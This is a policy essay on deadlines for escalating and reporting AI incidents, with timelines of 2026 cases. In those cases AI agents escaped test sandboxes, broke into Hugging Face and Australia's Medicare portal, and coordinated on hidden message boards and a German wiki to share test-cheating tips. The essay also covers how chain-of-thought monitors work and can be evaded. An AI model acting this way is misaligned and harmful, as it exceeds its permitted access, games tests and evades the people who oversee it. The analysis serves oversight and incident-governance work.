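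Section 1107.1 of the California Labor Code, which SB 53 added, requires the company to send the employee a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. The company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The quarterly briefing is a true internal escalation deadline. Its trigger is better than that of the nuclear deadline, which starts only when engineers finish their evaluation. In California, an employee's report goes to the board whether or not anyone else agrees with it. The weakness is that if she reports the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors may not hear about it for about three months.

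The monthly update lets the person who reported the problem tell whether the company is ignoring her. But the law sets no deadline for the company to finish investigating or correct the problem.

Many warnings will also fall outside the process. An engineer who mentions an odd result to her manager has not used the process, so no interval starts. If she thinks a model is unreliable but does not foresee a catastrophe, the law gives her no right to an update.

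SB 53 allows a company to set stricter internal deadlines for itself. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can face penalties if they don't follow it. If a framework gave employees two days to escalate a suspected incident, the state could enforce that limit. The British nuclear regulator similarly relies on operators' own written arrangements, but it can demand to approve them. A California developer has some reason to keep its framework vague, because any number it includes could later be the basis for a fine.

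OpenAI's framework commits the company to meeting legal deadlines for external reports but sets no limit in hours or days for the steps before them. Its section on incidents describes how staff sort potential incidents by severity, investigate them, notify internal teams and decide whether the law requires a report. It refers to a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan for the procedures.

### How OpenAI handles employees' concerns

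OpenAI's rules for its own staff set time limits mainly for responding to reports of misconduct. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. It will update the person who made the report within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. For complaints such as harassment or retaliation, it may contact that person again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

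The policy sets no time limits for AI safety concerns, which include unsafe model behaviour and weak safeguards. It encourages employees to raise them in ordinary discussions first, on the grounds that judging them often takes a lot of context. An employee who is uncomfortable with that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to the Compliance team or use an anonymous reporting line.

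Compliance then reviews the concern with relevant experts. It may decide that the right people have already considered the concern, or pass it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee. Compliance tells the employee when the review has ended. Under the policy, the review is meant to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and is not a formal investigation.

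The distinction can produce odd results. An employee who reports that a colleague intentionally skipped a required safety test is alleging misconduct, so she should get an update within 30 days. If she reports that every test was done properly but the model still seems to be deceiving its monitors, the policy sets no deadline for updating her. SB 53 would entitle her to monthly updates if she qualified for its protection and used the anonymous process, but the policy's section on safety concerns does not mention those updates.

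Treating the two differently is partly justified, because investigators can often establish whether someone broke a rule, while a disagreement about a model's danger may remain unresolved after months of research. That is a reason not to set a deadline for settling the disagreement, but it does not prevent the company from acknowledging a safety concern within two days or telling a senior person about it within a week. Managers must "promptly escalate" issues, which leaves the timing to them.

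### OpenAI's deadlines for telling the public

On 16 September 2026 OpenAI announced a voluntary procedure for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The announcement, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, accompanied six reports of such behaviour. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then investigate it and decide whether to publish it.

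The teams assign each case to one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents* that OpenAI will publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Gulf News, in *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, describes these time limits as aims and reports that cases needing a larger investigation have no fixed timetable.

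OpenAI's procedure covers behaviour that neither California's definition nor the European code clearly includes. OpenAI favours disclosure even when it isn't sure a case matters, and an employee who thinks the teams were wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership. This second route, like the first, has no time limit.

The main weakness is that the most serious cases are likely to have no deadline. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents' attack on the software platform Hugging Face, which led to much of the pressure for better disclosure, would have gone on the larger-investigation track (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Complex cases need more time, particularly when another company must repair its systems before attackers read about the flaw. But OpenAI says it may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, and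 a deadline for that notice would solve much of the problem without rushing the investigation.

Fried and Sabin's account also leaves open when the six and 12 business days begin. If they begin when an employee flags a case, they limit the time for internal review as well as for publication. If they begin only when the teams assign the case to a track, the teams could take weeks to choose one and still publish on time.

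### Thirty minutes to stop a model

OpenAI's shortest internal deadline concerns automated warnings. Its monitoring systems scan a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting) for signs of misbehaviour, and page researchers and security engineers when they detect something dangerous. Under OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

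This rule handles uncertainty differently from most deadlines in other industries. A valve maker's engineers can usually leave valves in service while they work out whether a spring is dangerous, but OpenAI's responders are expected to stop the model if they can't decide whether an alert is genuine. Delay therefore does not help anyone who wants the work to continue. Stopping is also relatively easy during training or testing, whereas shutting down a refinery can itself be dangerous.

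The 30 minutes start when responders are paged, so they don't include the time taken to detect the behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a related aim of raising an alert within 30 minutes. If detection and response each took 30 minutes, a model could continue for an hour after it first did something dangerous. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, and OpenAI says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

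The required monitoring covers training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use software tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers all tool use. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web. It can also miss things, because such monitoring can lead a model to hide its intentions, as OpenAI's own research found.

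When an employee notices something the monitors missed, the rule does not trigger an automatic page, and nobody has to stop the model if 30 minutes pass without an answer. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate concerns, which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run, but the announcement gives no time limits for those steps.

### Federal guidance and near misses

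In October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. It lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable AI agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents.

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or security measures. It does not have to injure anyone or affect another company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. This approach is much closer to the chemical industry's than to California's. The definition of a control incident excludes actions that an attacker caused,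 for example by planting hidden instructions in a document that the agent reads.

Three hypothetical events show how much the definitions differ. Nobody is injured in any of them.

| Event | California | EU code | Federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hackers copy a model's weights | No | Yes, if the breach is serious | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers without instructions | Only if it also deceived its developer and showed increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if the breach is serious | Yes |
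| An agent tries to leave its test environment, but a firewall stops it | Only on the same conditions | Probably not | Yes, at least as a near miss |

Companies should set criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, run drills, and create channels for outsiders to report problems. They should also build ways to block or stop an agent "rapidly", and write a policy that matches defined scenarios to planned responses. Such a policy could naturally include an internal deadline. The final practices cover coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies list incident severity scores as an area for future work, so two companies may still rate the same event differently.

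Near misses do not fit easily into a system built only on formal reports. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides for a May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. A developer could tell other companies about a model's failed escape attempt within days, even if no authority required a formal report.

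OpenAI is also working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the federal government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. California's SB 53 lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then follow the federal standard instead of California's if it first declares that it intends to.

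Because guidance documents qualify, this provision could make voluntary federal standards enforceable under California law. A developer that chose to follow a designated document and then failed to meet it would violate state law. The office could designate the October practices only if they included reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to California's.

### Internal and external clocks

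OpenAI's entries are company commitments. The others come from laws, except the EU's numerical limits, which come from a code that companies choose to sign. The table leaves out Article 73 because it covers high-risk systems rather than frontier models.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Length | Internal or external? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a critical safety incident (California) | Discovery | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | External |
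| Report a critical safety incident (New York, from 2027) | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | External |
| Warn of imminent danger (both states) | Discovery that an incident poses the danger | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | External |
| Report a serious incident (EU AI Act, Article 55) | Not defined | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" | External |
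| Report a serious incident (EU code) | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | External |
| Update an employee who reported a danger (California) | Anonymous report | The employee | Monthly | Internal |
| Share employees' reports with the leadership (California) | Anonymous report | Officers and directors | Quarterly | Internal |
| Acknowledge a misconduct report (OpenAI) | Employee's report | The employee | 2 business days | Internal |
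| Give an update on a misconduct report (OpenAI) | Employee's report | The employee | 30 days | Internal |
| Review an AI safety concern (OpenAI) | Employee's report | Compliance, then senior leaders or the board's committee if appropriate | None | Internal |
| Disclose misalignment (OpenAI) | Unclear | The public | 6 or 12 business days, or none for complex cases | External |
| Pause activity after a severe alert (OpenAI) | Page to responders | Responders | 30 minutes | Internal |

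## AI incidents of 2026: who knew what, and when

In 2026, AI agents from several companies got into computer systems that nobody had told them to enter. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (30 November 2026) that no such breakout had clearly met California's definition of a critical safety incident. In the United States, companies have therefore largely decided for themselves when to report these events.

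The delay in each case has up to three parts: detection (the time from the event until somebody at the company notices it), internal escalation, and external notification. Most of the dates come from the companies themselves, often in accounts they gave after an incident became public.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents running on those models got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI also described what its staff had seen in the weeks before the break-in.

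| Date (2026) | Who | What they saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team | Saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Traced an alert to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Leaders of incident response | Dealt with an outage that agents had caused, without grasping the significance of the message board |
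| 7 July | OpenAI | Resumed its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | Breached Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had suffered an attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's responders | Investigated a new alert about activity on the company's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI's responders | Connected that activity to the attack and told Hugging Face |
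| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

The internal team noticed the first signs about 46 days before the breach. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. Its members may have kept the observation to themselves, or they may have told a manager who saw no danger in it, and these failures would need different remedies.

The responders who investigated the 27 June alert knew that agents were using a message board. Eight days later, the board's existence was still "not apparent" to the leaders handling the outage, even though both groups worked on incident response.

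This probably mattered most on 7 July, when the tests resumed. OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents were back on the internet the next day and had built a new message board. Leaders who understood that agents in separate tests had been helping one another would have had a good reason to wait. They might still have gone ahead, since the on-call staff in June had known about the earlier board and let the test run.

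OpenAI acknowledged in a separate summary that weaknesses in how it "responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed to the incident. The summary and the technical report, published the same day, differ slightly on how far the company was at fault. The summary states that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report states that they "could have".

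OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Its staff had seen similar behaviour in May, six weeks before it. Acting on that observation could therefore have gained far more time than faster automatic detection, although it would not have revealed the July attack, because the observation concerned earlier activity.

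After the breach, the delay was in detection, with eight days passing between the first intrusion on 11 July and the alert on 19 July. Even Hugging Face's announcement of an attack by AI agents did not lead OpenAI to identify the agents as its own. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* summarises OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference as dating the customer enquiry to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that sources told Reuters the companies first communicated on about 20 July, though the sources may not have counted the enquiry. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI explained what had happened.

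OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face within about a day of the alert, and told the public a day later.

Outsiders have checked only part of this account. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine its agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The period that matters most to internal escalation came earlier and included the observation in May, the alert in June and the decisions of 5 July. OpenAI's own account is the only source for those events.

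In September, the independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and apparently begun probing the site by 13 May, 59 days before the breach. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reported that OpenAI had already disclosed one aspect of this activity, and that there was no evidence the probing had led to a breach at the time. Wiedermann-Moeller called it a missed opportunity to prevent the July attack. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's detection, but nothing shows that anyone at the company noticed the probing in May and failed to report it.

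### Warnings that reached the executives

On 29 September *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had e-mailed top executives months before the breach, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures in response. DT Next reprinted the report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*.

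The reporters had seen the messages, but the claim that nothing changed comes from anonymous employees. An OpenAI spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. The newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright and disclosed this in the article.

OpenAI acknowledged in its own summary that it did not run its chain-of-thought monitoring on the tests that led to the breach, which supports part of the complaint. In July, a source had told Reuters that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests. OpenAI replied that the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them when asked.

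These e-mails reached people with authority. The executives read the warning, weighed it against the release schedule and went ahead, much as managers at Texas City had heard their workers' fears and kept cutting costs. The e-mails were about monitoring in general, so they contained no prediction of the attack on Hugging Face. Without exact dates, it is impossible to say how many days the executives had to act.

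### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented delay involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In November the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages in parliament, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* used them to reconstruct events almost day by day.

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal early on 19 June, local time. (KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but the other accounts agree on June.) The agent retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it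 happened.

OpenAI told the government 29 days later, on 10 September, in an e-mail sent at 2.42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. The cybersecurity staff of Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it during a daily check at 2.12 p.m. the next day.

The government was responsible for some of the remaining delay. The agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw and rated the incident low-impact. It then informed Australia's digital intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September and the prime minister's office on 19 September, nine days after the e-mail arrived. OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

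The portal therefore stayed online with a known flaw for 34 days after OpenAI documented the incident. A criminal who found the same flaw could have used it throughout that time. This is the strongest objection to waiting for a complete investigation, because the agency could have closed the portal without knowing exactly what the agent had done.

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and that its choice of a public mailbox was unacceptable. But the agency, too, wanted to control when the breach was announced. On 18 September its security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement.

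### What OpenAI told parliament

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected, but had since learned that it was "better to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its e-mail.

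The committee asked why the company had not gone straight to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. This suggests that the people who chose the mailbox did not expect a political reaction. Neither his explanation nor the tabled documents, which are mostly the government's own correspondence, show when senior executives learned of the breach.

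To show improvement, Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors models during training tests as they run, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. The Medicare notice came 83 days after the breach. Detecting the event as it happened would account for much of the difference, so the newer case does not show how quickly OpenAI would report an old incident found in its files.

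That question will come up again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents by the time of the hearing, and that its review of past tests goes back to November 2025. If the review found a November 2025 break-in in October 2026, detection alone would have taken about 11 months.

OpenAI's new promise is also less firm than it first sounded. Kwon told the committee that the company would notify people even before it fully understood what had happened. Nine days later Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, said it contacts an affected organisation once it is "confident" that it has identified an incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported that he did not commit to a time limit and was waiting to see whether Singapore would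 set one. OpenAI can be confident that an incident happened before it fully understands it, but the company still decides when it is confident.

Lehane said, reasonably, that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear as soon as the company knows. An early notice followed by a fuller one would serve both groups. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would already notify Australian authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". He also said Anthropic's own review had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems.

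### The German wiki

For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a little-used German programming site, to exchange tips on cheating in tests. Moderators began deleting the pages in June. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity later stopped abruptly, after visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. The independent researchers who discovered this inferred that OpenAI's staff had found the agents and shut them down. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish when OpenAI first knew.

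Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published its report. It denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which did not cover the whole accusation, and it did not say when it had learned of the activity. If the employees were right, the company's leaders already knew, and the delay came from their decision not to tell outsiders.

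US Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach, he and a colleague asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several more unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October.

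In one incident, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

In another incident, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, but nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected it. Anthropic then told the police within a couple of weeks at most, whereas Services Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach until at least 29 days after OpenAI had documented it.

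Days after Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force put an official in charge of designing a process for laboratories to report incidents. The force had already said that developers must disclose them "immediately".

The public learned in September that Google's Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They do not say when Google or the three companies found out. Using an outside laboratory adds a step to reporting, because its staff may notice a problem before anyone at the developer does.

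### The delays divided

A blank cell means the published accounts above give no usable date. The final column shows the time from the event until the company first told an affected party or, where marked, the public.

| Incident | Detection | Internal escalation | External notification | Whole delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: message board before the Hugging Face breach | About 2 weeks | More than 5 weeks | | |
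| OpenAI: Hugging Face breach | 8 days | About 1 day | Same day | 9 days |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | At most 54 days | | At least 29 days, including any internal delay | 83 days |
| OpenAI: German wiki | | | Weeks, according to employees | |
| Anthropic: three organisations | | | | Up to 4 months (public) |
| Anthropic: visa forms | | | | Up to 5 months (public) |
| Anthropic: false police tip | About 2 months | | 2 weeks or so at most | 2 to 3 months |
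| Google: three companies | | | Nearly 2 months (public) | |

In the first row, detection is the time from the first message on 12 May to the internal team's observation. Escalation is the time from that observation to 5 July, when the leaders still did not understand it. In the second row, escalation took one day, from the alert until OpenAI had stopped the tests and made the connection.

Both figures for internal escalation come from OpenAI's technical report. In the other six cases, nobody outside the companies can tell whether an engineer's warning took an hour or a month to reach an executive. The table may also omit the longest delays. An incident that a company has not yet found has no detection date, so the table over-represents problems caught relatively early. General Motors' average for completed recalls had a similar bias because it left out the company's oldest open cases.

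### The European inquiry

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. By mid-October the office had judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta.

It isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the attack. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack arguably caused none of these. The European Commission's guidance does count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* added that the reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI used it only internally.

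The investigation may therefore have to determine whether the duty applied before it can determine whether OpenAI met it. Outsiders also have difficulty judging timing. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. Fischer and Presta's article of 30 November does not mention an outcome of the Hugging Face investigation.

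## Should AI developers face internal escalation deadlines?

In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents under test had reached the internet without permission, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Applying other industries' time limits to that observation is one way to judge whether an internal deadline would have helped. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that the agents had reached the web by 26 May. Published accounts don't give the exact day the team noticed, so the table assumes it was between 26 and 31 May.

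| Rule | What is due | Limit expires | Distance from the breach of 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| European aviation, 72 hours | The individual's report to the employer | 29 May to 3 June | 38 to 43 days before |
| US pipelines, 10 working days | The company's report to the regulator | 9 to 12 June | 29 to 32 days before |
| US nuclear, 60 days | A finished evaluation, or an interim report to the regulator | 25 to 30 July | 14 to 19 days after |

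The aviation and pipeline limits would also have expired before 27 June, when on-call staff advised that a hacking test could continue, and before OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July. The nuclear limit of sixty days may suit an engineer who has to calculate how a stiff spring behaves under pressure, but it would have been useless here because the agents caused a breach less than sixty days after they were first observed accessing the internet.

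The test favours all three rules because it assumes that the observation would have triggered their deadlines. If the team discussed what it saw but never wrote it up, the nuclear rule's 60 days might never have begun. Under the aviation rule, a team member who honestly saw no danger would have had no duty to report.

An escalation deadline also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. According to The Next Web, OpenAI saw its models escaping in late May and let the evaluation run. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. A deadline can help with signs that leaders missed, but it helps much less with signs they saw and discounted.

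### Who wants which deadline

Most of the public argument is about external notification. OpenAI wants common standards for reporting AI incidents, with each government choosing its own deadline. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, compared the proposal to existing norms for reporting software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Two days earlier, K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, had said that Singapore and other countries had asked the major developers to share incident details immediately.

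Others want the laws to cover more incidents. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, who pointed out that American transparency laws would not cover events like the agents' takeover of a German wiki. He wants lawmakers to expand them so that the public hears of the next incident, whichever company causes it. Shorter deadlines alone would not achieve this. Illinois, like New York, will set a 72-hour limit from the start of 2027, but Fischer and Presta note that both states use essentially the same narrow definition as California.

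Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would go further by giving developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents. OpenAI's report would have been due between 2 and 7 June if the late-May observation had counted as discovery, but the seven days might not have started until after the breach if discovery meant a formal conclusion by the company.

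Researchers have mostly designed systems for governments too. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would class frontier AI as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and certain risky biological research, and legally require incident reporting. However, it covers incidents after deployment, and the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach had not been released. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) excludes whistleblowing. The think tank GovAI comes closer to addressing the problem of early warnings. According to Hoefer, it recommends extending reporting to near misses and encouraging candid, early reports.

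Even external deadlines backed by penalties are rare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, found only three provisions that state both a reporting period and a consequence for failing to report, two of them from the EU.

There is much less explicit support for internal deadlines. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines companies' escalation procedures and gave OpenAI 25% on that measure. OpenAI had a "fast track" for sending urgent reports to its safety advisory group, but the reviewers complained that it did not specify what anyone would then do about the danger. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI companies, welcomed the time limits in OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, but those limits cover how soon the company replies to an employee, not how soon the warning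 reaches a decision-maker.

The federal practices of October 2026 take a more promising approach by tying escalation to a decision instead of a number of days. Organisations should start or resume a training run or evaluation only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If OpenAI had followed this practice on 7 July, somebody would have had to brief the leaders before the tests resumed. But leaders can be satisfied because they haven't heard the bad news, so the practice would work better if staff first had to list every unresolved warning.

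Support for external deadlines should therefore not count as support for internal ones. Anyone arguing for an internal deadline has to base the case on delays inside the company and answer several objections that are stronger for AI than for valves or aircraft.

### No agreed definition of a defect

Employees can hardly meet a deadline for reporting an incident if nobody has defined what counts as one. A technician can tell when a relief valve opens late because it has a specified opening pressure, but most of what a language model does has no comparable specification. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that some incident databases count events that nearly caused harm, while the EU's AI Act counts only those that did. It is also unsettled whether a recurring failure is one incident or many.

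In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases to find out where such definitions fail. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. They were less reliable for harm that builds up gradually, such as psychological harm to chatbot users, because individual conversations may not look serious.

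Gomez and colleagues also criticised the European and Californian laws for usually requiring reports only after harm has occurred. They would escalate a few kinds of event immediately, including theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control over a model. They cited as precedent the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

An internal deadline needs less agreement than a law does, because a company can start the clock when an agent departs from the company's own instructions. Under the federal practices, operators should define each agent's security boundaries and permitted actions. If an agent that should be offline gets online, it has departed from a specified requirement, which is a nonconformance whether or not anyone thinks it dangerous. OpenAI's team could have recognised it as one in May.

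This answer does not cover harm to the chatbot users. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating that harm as banks treat fraud, by setting a normal range for losses and escalating when they fall outside it. The deadline would then start when a statistic leaves its normal range, but developers have not yet agreed which statistics to collect. The objection is therefore a good reason not to impose one deadline on every kind of AI harm, though it is a weak argument against a deadline for agents that break their limits.

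### Too many alerts

AI developers can generate far more warnings than any refinery. Lehane said that OpenAI's review of past tests involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for people to examine. If every flagged item had to reach a senior person within a day, that person would soon stop reading them.

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that when companies report to outsiders, voluntary channels generally suit near misses and anomalies better, and that overly broad mandatory triggers could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The European aviation evidence gives this some support, since mandatory reports there seem to have displaced voluntary ones. But a company could require its staff to escalate near misses internally without reporting those incidents to a government, so the Forum's argument has less force against internal deadlines.

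Treating reports from people separately from automated alerts would also help. In a 2025 study of generative-AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Cloud service failures may differ from misbehaviour by an agent, so the proportion may not carry over, but monitoring alone would probably still miss many incidents. Human reports are also likely to be few enough for somebody to read.

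Grouping related incidents would reduce the volume further. Gomez and colleagues propose assessing incidents together if they share a root cause, as EU rules already require financial firms to do for related computer failures. At OpenAI, the late-May observation, the June alert and the July outage all involved agents using an unauthorised message board. If staff had been required to check for earlier cases, they would have recognised the June alert as a repeat, which is harder to dismiss.

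Grouping is also risky because, if the first explanation is wrong, staff may apply it to everything added to the group later, as Davis-Besse's engineers did when they kept blaming leaking flanges. Someone who did not write the original explanation should therefore review it whenever a group grows.

### Box-ticking

An employee can easily meet a deadline for passing on a warning by sending an e-mail that nobody reads, and a manager can comply by replying that the team is monitoring the situation. There is reason to take this seriously at AI companies, because OpenAI's executives, according to *The New York Times*, answered a direct warning about weak monitoring by saying that testing had to move quickly.

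The best remedy is to also require whoever receives the warning to record whether the activity will continue, continue with restrictions or stop, and why. A careless manager could still write "acceptable risk" every time, but the record would carry a name and a date, and a board or regulator could later compare the reasons with what happened.

In a stronger version, a company could pause an activity if nobody answers an employee's warning in time, so that nobody can keep a test running simply by not answering. This would extend the principle of OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe automated alerts to warnings from employees, with a longer limit.

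Neither remedy stops a leader who understands the warning but cares more about the release. An internal deadline makes that choice visible within the company, so the board might object. If the board agrees with the leader, only someone outside the company can change the outcome.

### Evidence for lawyers

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Such a report would help prevent the next incident, but it would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. General Motors' settlement is a warning to company lawyers, because prosecutors used findings by the company's own engineers to establish when it knew of the defect.

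The danger to AI developers currently looks smaller than it was for GM. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer-crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own. But if a company had been warned in writing that its agents were breaking into other systems and kept the test running, a prosecutor would have a better argument that the access was intentional.

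Keeping warnings out of writing protects a company less than it seems to. AI tests leave logs, and staff discuss the tests in dated messages, so investigators can often reconstruct who knew what. A company with no escalation record may then face damaging evidence with nothing to show that it responded properly.

Lawmakers could still reduce the fear by barring regulators from using an employee's first report as evidence against that employee, and from fining a company merely because the report exists. The logs and messages behind the report should remain available. Otherwise a company could protect any embarrassing fact by putting it in a safety report, and people harmed by an agent would lose evidence they need.

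### Secrecy

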